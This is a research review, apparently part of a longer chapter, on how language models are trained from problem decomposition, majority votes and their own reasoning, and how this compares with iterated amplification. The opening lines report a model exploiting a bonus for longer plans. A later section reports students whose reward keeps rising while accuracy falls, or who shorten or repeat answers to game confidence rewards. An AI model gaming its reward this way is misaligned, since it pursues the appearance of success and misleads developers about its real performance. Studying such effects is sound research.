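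During training, the plans tended to shrink to fewer functions. A plan with one function is ordinary programming, so this gradually removes the advantage of splitting the problem. When the researchers added a bonus for longer plans, the model learned to exploit it.

### Subproblems that help a student

A problem can be broken down correctly into subproblems that don't help a student model solve it. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) test for this in *MagicBeanStalk* by giving the student the solved subproblems as examples and checking whether it does better on the original problem.

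Their student, gpt-oss-120b, is an OpenAI model whose weights are public. They started from about 78,000 mathematics problems. In eight attempts at each, the student always succeeded on about 82% and always failed on about 6%, so only 12% were useful for reinforcement learning. MagicBeanStalk uses hard problems to make new ones of suitable difficulty:

1. A teacher model solves a hard problem and splits it into at most three subproblems that exercise the skills it needs.
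2. The software keeps the split only if the solved subproblems help at least one student that had failed the original problem every time. It then splits the subproblems in the same way, up to three levels down.
3. The teacher writes harder versions of the smallest subproblems and combines them, level by level, into a new problem with a similar structure.
4. The software keeps the new problem if the target student solves it in some attempts but not all.

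In a separate test on 98 problems that the student had always failed, giving it one solved subproblem raised its average success rate to 46.9%. The student evidently had much of the necessary ability but needed a hint about how to use it.

The researchers trained copies of the student on different sets of problems. The table gives their average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks under two limits on answer length.

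| Training problems | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 75.9 |
| Useful problems selected from the original collection | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| New versions of problems, written without splitting | 66.4 | 75.6 |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6 | 77.4 |

Doubling the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 helped the untrained student more than any of the training did. All the training used the shorter limit, so much of the gain at 16,000 tokens probably came from learning to finish sooner. MagicBeanStalk's advantage fell from 8.3 points to 1.5 at the longer limit. But on a set of 47 harder contest problems, MagicBeanStalk raised the score at 32,000 tokens from 16.2% to 27.1%, which shorter answers can't easily explain.

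The method may be more useful where experts are expensive. It made more than 14,000 training problems from 340 questions that experts had collected about corporate loan agreements. Training on these problems raised a small Qwen3 model's score from 32.4% to 39.3% on one financial test and from 65.9% to 68.3% on another. The researchers didn't train a student on the original 340 questions for comparison.

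The teachers also write the answers to the new problems, so no program checks them. When three leading models reviewed a sample of 150 mathematics problems, all three rejected 8% of the answers.

### Tool use, one call at a time

Splitting a task into steps also helps when a model must use several tools in order. In one example, a user asked a travel assistant to set a budget of 50,000 yuan, but the budget tool accepted only dollars. Qwen3-8B called the currency converter and the budget tool at the same time, so it gave the budget tool a placeholder instead of the dollar amount. After training with a method called D-CORE, it converted the money first, got $7,142.86, and then set the budget.

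In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own demonstrations. They showed it a request with a correct sequence of tool calls and asked it to list the subtasks. The model then worked through each subtask separately, and software joined the results into one reasoning trace. The researchers kept a trace only if its tool calls matched the correct ones. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 traces with only the request as input, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples.

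| Model | BFCLv3 (tool calls), all tasks | BFCLv3, conversations with several turns | τ-bench (customer service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| The same, with only reinforcement learning | 65.9 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| xLAM2-8B, a specialised model | 72.0 | 69.1 | 42.4 |
| D-CORE, 8 billion weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

The improvement depended on showing the model correct solutions. Without them, training on the model's own splits lowered its τ-bench score from 29.0% to 20.3%. With correct solutions and a few examples of splitting, the score rose to 37.1%. When Qwen3-Max, a stronger model, supplied the solutions instead, the score was 29.6%, hardly better than with no training. (These figures are for fine-tuning without the later reinforcement learning.)

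The model wrote the reasoning itself, so in that respect the method needs no stronger teacher, as Xu and colleagues say. But the model worked backwards from solutions that it often couldn't have found, much as the student in LeAct explained a poker solver's moves.

### Who wrote the splits

A method that relies on a stronger teacher to break problems into easier ones may only pass the teacher's ability down to the student. When the student breaks them down itself, any new ability must come from its own practice and the checker.

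| System | Who split or simplified the problems | What checked the results | What the student got from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | The student | Numerical integration | Ten training problems, some by GPT-4o; the larger student had also learned from DeepSeek-R1 |
| VERIFY-RL | Rules of calculus | A symbolic mathematics program | The rules |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-V3 | Lean | Proof outlines and informal reasoning |
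| DecompRL | The student | Hidden tests | Problems and tests |
| MagicBeanStalk | Leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | The students' success rates and other models | Splits, new problems and answers |
| D-CORE | The student, with a correct solution in view | The correct tool calls | Solutions |

LADDER's smaller student is the clearest example of a model improving without a stronger teacher to split problems for it. But GPT-4o could already solve every problem in that test, so it doesn't show that the method can solve problems no existing model can. DecompRL is stronger evidence on this point, because its student solved some problems that the same model didn't solve with other training and the same number of tokens.

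MagicBeanStalk passes ability from stronger models to weaker ones, although its teachers weren't clearly stronger than all its students. Lu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek v4 Flash on the same problems, which raised its average from 72.4% to 77.9%. Even before training, it had scored higher than the three teachers they tested, the best of which was Claude Opus 4.6 at 71.6%. However, the 16,000-token limit may have lowered the scores of teachers that reason at greater length, and the comparison left out two of the five teachers. A student can also learn from a weaker teacher's problems if it learns to solve them by its own methods.

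DeepSeek-Prover-V2 falls in between, because a stronger model wrote the outlines but the small prover had to supply formal steps to complete a proof. The joined proof could therefore be better than what either model would have written alone.

### How close this comes to iterated amplification

Of these systems, DecompRL most resembles iterated amplification in how it produces answers. Copies of one model plan the work and write the parts, and software, rather than a person, combines them. But DecompRL leaves out distillation, so solving a hard problem still takes many model calls. Decugis and colleagues suggest training an ordinary model on the solutions so that it can answer in one call, but they haven't yet done this.

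D-CORE and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 both combine amplification and distillation, since the student learns from a solution joined from the solutions to easier parts. In both, a model splits the problems instead of a person. D-CORE still needs somebody to supply a correct solution to every training task, so it can't produce demonstrations of tasks that nobody has solved. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 needs only the statement of a theorem, because Lean can check a proof that no person has written.

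LADDER is further from iterated amplification because it never combines answers. The integral of an easier function is usually not part of the harder integral, so solving it only gives the student practice. LADDER chooses the practice problems that a person would otherwise have to choose, as with the curriculum of small puzzles in the 2018 experiment. MagicBeanStalk combines small problems into larger ones, but the student must then solve each larger problem without help.

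Iterated amplification also repeats the process, with each student helping to teach the next. LADDER generated all its practice integrals before training started, and D-CORE used the original model to make its demonstrations. Neither experiment tested whether the improved student could break problems down better for another round.

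## Training a model on its own longer reasoning, without a checker

In mathematics and coding, a program or a known answer can expose a bad solution, but no program can check whether a legal opinion is sound or a transit plan suits a city. A model can still reason about such a task for longer than usual or try it many times. If this produces better answers, developers can use them as demonstrations for the next student. But it is hard to choose which answers to keep when nobody knows the right one.

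### Voting among a model's own answers

The simplest method, from Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, is a majority vote:

1. The model writes 32 reasoning traces for each question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. Software finds the final answer that the most traces reach.
3. It keeps every trace that reaches this answer and discards the rest.
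4. The developers fine-tune the model on the traces they have kept.

In one of their questions, a family orders a $10 appetiser and four main courses at $20 each, then adds a 20% tip. Two traces correctly give 90 × 1.2 = $108. A third omits the appetiser and gives $96. The majority answer is $108, so the student trains on the two traces that reached it.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent samples is right 60% of the time. The vote is right if at least three samples are:

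10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five samples are right. A student that learned to give the voted answer would be right 68% of the time in one call. If its mistakes were again independent, a second round would raise this to 81% and a third to 95%.

However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model averages 60% because it is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where most traces misread the question in the same way. Voting raises accuracy on the first half to 99% but lowers it on the second to 16%. The average is then 58%, slightly worse than with a single answer. Training also makes the samples more alike, because a student that has learned the voted answer gives it nearly every time, so another vote on the same question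 adds little.

Voting works better when a question has many possible answers, because unrelated mistakes rarely lead to the same wrong answer. On school arithmetic, Huang and colleagues found that the larger the majority for an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right.

### One round of voting in 2022

The main experiment used Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the six tests.

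| Test | Original, one answer | Original, vote | Student, one answer | Student, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A3 (whether one text follows from another) | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |

PaLM is long out of date, but the comparison between columns is still useful. After distillation, the student's single answers on GSM8K scored only about one point below the original model's votes. People had supplied the training questions without answers, and eight worked solutions for the prompt.

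The student scored 73.5% on GSM8K when it trained on the reasoning traces and voted answers, but 61.6% when it trained only on the voted answers. When the model also had to write its practice questions, starting from ten real ones, the student scored 66.2%.

The practice questions came from the same collections as the test questions, so the student may have partly learned the conventions of each test. But a student trained on all six collections also improved on six others, for example from 35.8% to 39.0% on another set of arithmetic problems. Voting still helped the student after training, so a second round of training might have helped too, but Huang and colleagues reported only one.

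### Slightly harder problems in each round

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, ran dozens of rounds of training on simpler tasks. They first trained a model with 14 million weights on correct solutions to easy problems. In each later round, the model answered problems slightly harder than any it had trained on, then trained on its own answers. This works because a model that has learned to add 16-digit numbers can often add 17-digit numbers.

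In the first task, the researchers wrote numbers backwards, so 47 + 85 = 132 became 74 + 58 = 231. The network could then write the units first and carry as it went, like a person adding on paper. It started with two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. Each round added 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, and the network was still almost perfect at 100 digits.

| Task | Correct examples went up to | How software filtered the answers | The network reached |
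|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | No filter | 100 digits |
| Copying a string | 10 digits | No filter | Over 120 digits |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Length | About 75 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | Length and vote | 9 × 9 digits |
| Path through a maze of 30 points | 9 moves | Vote | About 30 moves |

Wrong answers were usually too short, because the network had dropped a digit or a step. The length filter therefore compares the answers in a batch and removes any that are much shorter than the longest.

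For the vote, the researchers trained several networks from different random starting points and kept only the answers on which nearly all of them agreed. On products of a 5-digit and a 6-digit number, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, but when at least four of the five agreed, their answer was right 93.3% of the time. Unlike with Huang's vote, the researchers could discard problems on which the networks disagreed, because software could generate as many problems as they liked. In the mazes, voting worked about as well as a program that checked each move.

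These tasks suit the method unusually well. The number of digits measures difficulty exactly, and nobody has such a measure for legal opinions. A 100-digit sum needs the same procedure as a 16-digit one, repeated more times, so success at long sums is little evidence that the method would work on problems that need a new idea. The method also needs each step up in difficulty to be small. When the network had to multiply without writing out the steps, it couldn't manage even slightly larger products, so it had no good answers to learn from.

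The researchers also reached 10 × 10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41 by increasing the difficulty in larger steps. But to choose the steps, they used correct answers to see how hard a problem the network could solve, which a developer without a checker couldn't do.

### When errors accumulate

Without filtering, the network's accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed within ten rounds, and it got only 13.7% of 6-digit by 6-digit multiplications right. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche". Training on wrong answers from one round makes the network less accurate on the longer problems in the next, so it produces more wrong answers.

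To find out how much error the network could tolerate, the researchers added deliberate mistakes to its training data. Accuracy held until the errors reached a certain level, then crashed. The network tolerated more errors in round 20 than in round 5. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits or digits that were off by one, did more harm than random numbers. This fits iterated amplification, where a student can average out the overseer's random errors but learns the consistent ones.

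The network rarely corrected its old mistakes. On the 19-digit sums it had answered wrongly, its accuracy fell further in later rounds. It could still improve on longer sums, apparently by memorising the wrong answers as exceptions.

Model collapse is a broader problem, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output gets worse. This can happen even if every output is acceptable, because a sample can miss rare kinds of text. Suppose one text in a thousand uses an unusual kind of argument. A sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing no such text, and a model trained only on that sample may never use the argument again. Over many rounds of training, the model's outputs become more alike.

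Some researchers, including Shumailov and colleagues, have suggested this decline is inevitable. Lee and colleagues' review also describes ways to prevent it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep the original data in the training set instead of replacing them with generated text. Others limit the proportion of generated text or filter it with a reliable method. In the example, keeping the original texts leaves the unusual argument available in every round.

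Real data prevent this kind of forgetting, but they don't necessarily correct mistakes on harder tasks. Lee and colleagues kept all two million correct sums in training, and ordinary addition still failed without the length filter. Correct 10-digit sums don't contradict a wrong answer to a 15-digit sum. A developer whose human demonstrations cover only easy tasks would have the same problem. A few hard demonstrations might help more, because Jelassi and colleagues found that adding a few correct long examples could let a network multiply longer numbers.

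### When a model learns to agree with itself

Instead of copying the winning traces, a student can learn from votes by reinforcement learning, earning a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches the majority. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what this does to the student. In the usual form of training, a penalty discourages the student from moving far from its starting point. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of the penalty, a full update would change p to

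p × k / (p × k + 1 − p), where k = e^(1/β)

If p starts at 40% and k is 3, p rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. Real updates raise p by less than this, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not it is right.

The experiment used a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 17,000 math problems. At first, training on the voted answers worked as well as training on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Then the student's accuracy on three contests fell while its reward kept rising. Better settings only postponed the decline. In the most stable run, the decline came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

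Rewarding a student for its own confidence had the same problem. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the student wrote shorter and shorter answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word made the student repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. Two of its usual answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. In the other 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. Still, training on a problem the model usually got wrong could correct its answers to other problems. Training may have made the model follow its preferences more consistently, which helped where those preferences were right.

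This fits the elicitation hypothesis, since the early gains seem to come from abilities the model already had. *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, a theoretical paper, calls this process "sharpening". It finds that fine-tuning a model on answers it has selected itself is the best possible approach in the worst case, provided the original model already gives good answers often enough. Sharpening can do little on tasks where the model almost never gives good answers.

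He and colleagues still recommend the method for small sets of problems, on which the student didn't collapse. For example, a developer could let a model practise briefly on the questions it is about to answer.

### Writing, judgment and research

Voting is hard to apply to writing, because two good legal opinions never have the same wording. *Semantic Voting* (2025) proposes a version for open-ended tasks that compares meanings instead. A similar method from He and colleagues groups answers by meaning and rewards each in proportion to the size of its group. If six of ten summaries describe a novel as being about revenge, each of the six gets a reward of 0.6. This could remove accidental errors, such as naming the wrong character as the one who dies. But it would also penalise the only summary to mention a subtler theme, and on hard tasks the best answer may be the rarest.

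A model could also judge its own work. One example, from the discussion of harsimony's *Bootstrapping Language Models* (2022), is a model that writes short stories and trains on the best. The stories can improve only until the judge can no longer tell good ones from very good ones, a limit that also applies to human judges. If the model judges better than it writes, it has room to improve, but each round of training uses up some of that room. In work by He and colleagues, a model checked its own solutions to problems that are easier to check than to solve. It kept improving without the collapse they saw with voting, though they call this evidence preliminary.

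Human writing can also provide a reward without anyone labelling it. In one method that He and colleagues review, the model reasons before it predicts the next piece of a text. The reward depends on how much the reasoning helps the model predict what comes next, much as LeAct scored explanations of an expert's moves. This works for any subject people have written about. But the target is what a person wrote, so the method rewards understanding human work rather than improving on it.

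*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuing human labels, so Huang's single round would not qualify. In one of its examples, a Llama 3 model rated web pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on these ratings chose pages for pretraining. Training on the chosen pages raised scores by 12% on MMLU and 24% on ARC compared with training on unfiltered pages. People had written the pages, so this is evidence that a model can select good examples but does not show whether it can write better ones.

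*Continually self-improving AI* comes closer to a model that writes its own training material. In one project, a model added synthetic text to a fixed collection of human writing and improved its pretraining without help from a stronger model. In another, AI searched for better training algorithms, and software implemented its ideas. Experiments could show which ideas worked, so this kind of research has a checker. No such experiment can test a historian's interpretation or a proposal for a new law, and there is much less evidence that models can teach themselves to produce better ones.

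### Whether this is iterated amplification

Participants in the forum thread *Paper: Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* discussed whether Huang's method was a form of iterated amplification. One compared having a model reason and then training on its conclusions to having people think and then training a student on theirs, with the model standing in for a person. The same participant thought the method gave sceptics a chance to look for failures in a real system. Another pointed out that the paper had not tested repeated rounds, which iterated amplification depends on.

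Self-training most resembles amplification when it uses long reasoning, because a reasoning trace can solve parts of a problem and combine the results. A vote is less similar, since each sample answers the whole question and the vote can only select an answer that one sample already gave. In amplification, an overseer can ask separately how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in water, then combine the answers into a conclusion that neither call gave. The overseer also decides what makes an answer good, whereas the only standard in self-training is agreement among samples.

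Participants in the thread also disagreed about whether making a model more consistent should make it more accurate. One compared the model to a child who learns mathematics by practising whatever feels right, and another mentioned cranks who become surer of their theories without outside correction. A more optimistic participant thought that a roughly accurate picture of the world would become more accurate if training made it more consistent. In He and colleagues' experiments, training first improved accuracy and later produced false certainty.

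Reinforcement learning with checked answers uses a similar loop, but the checker adds information the model didn't have, so it can correct the model even when its most common answer is wrong. Suppose that in 16 attempts at a problem, two are right, nine share one wrong answer, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. A vote would reward the nine attempts that agree, while a checker would reward the two that are right.

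Some people see amplification in training with a checker too, since a model spends a long time finding an answer and then learns to find it faster. An early 2025 comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argued that much of the point of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was to generate training data for its successors. Developers could take a session that eventually reached the right answer, delete the dead ends and train the next model on the rest. The comment was an outsider's speculation, and the method assumes that somebody can tell which sessions succeeded.

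AI companies' reliance on checked answers is weak evidence against iterated amplification. Where a checker exists, it is easy to use, so developers would use it even if amplification also worked. Sceptics of amplification think companies rely on checked answers because unaided reasoning didn't take models far enough. Some of them blame the models, while others think reasoning itself is limited, because it can't make up for missing evidence and often takes more work than an experiment.

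Others doubt that training amplifies a model's ability, even with a checker. In one set of experiments, models trained with a checker solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more with 256 attempts per problem. This suggests that training made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, without adding new ones. The models had at most 32 billion weights, though, and larger ones may behave differently.
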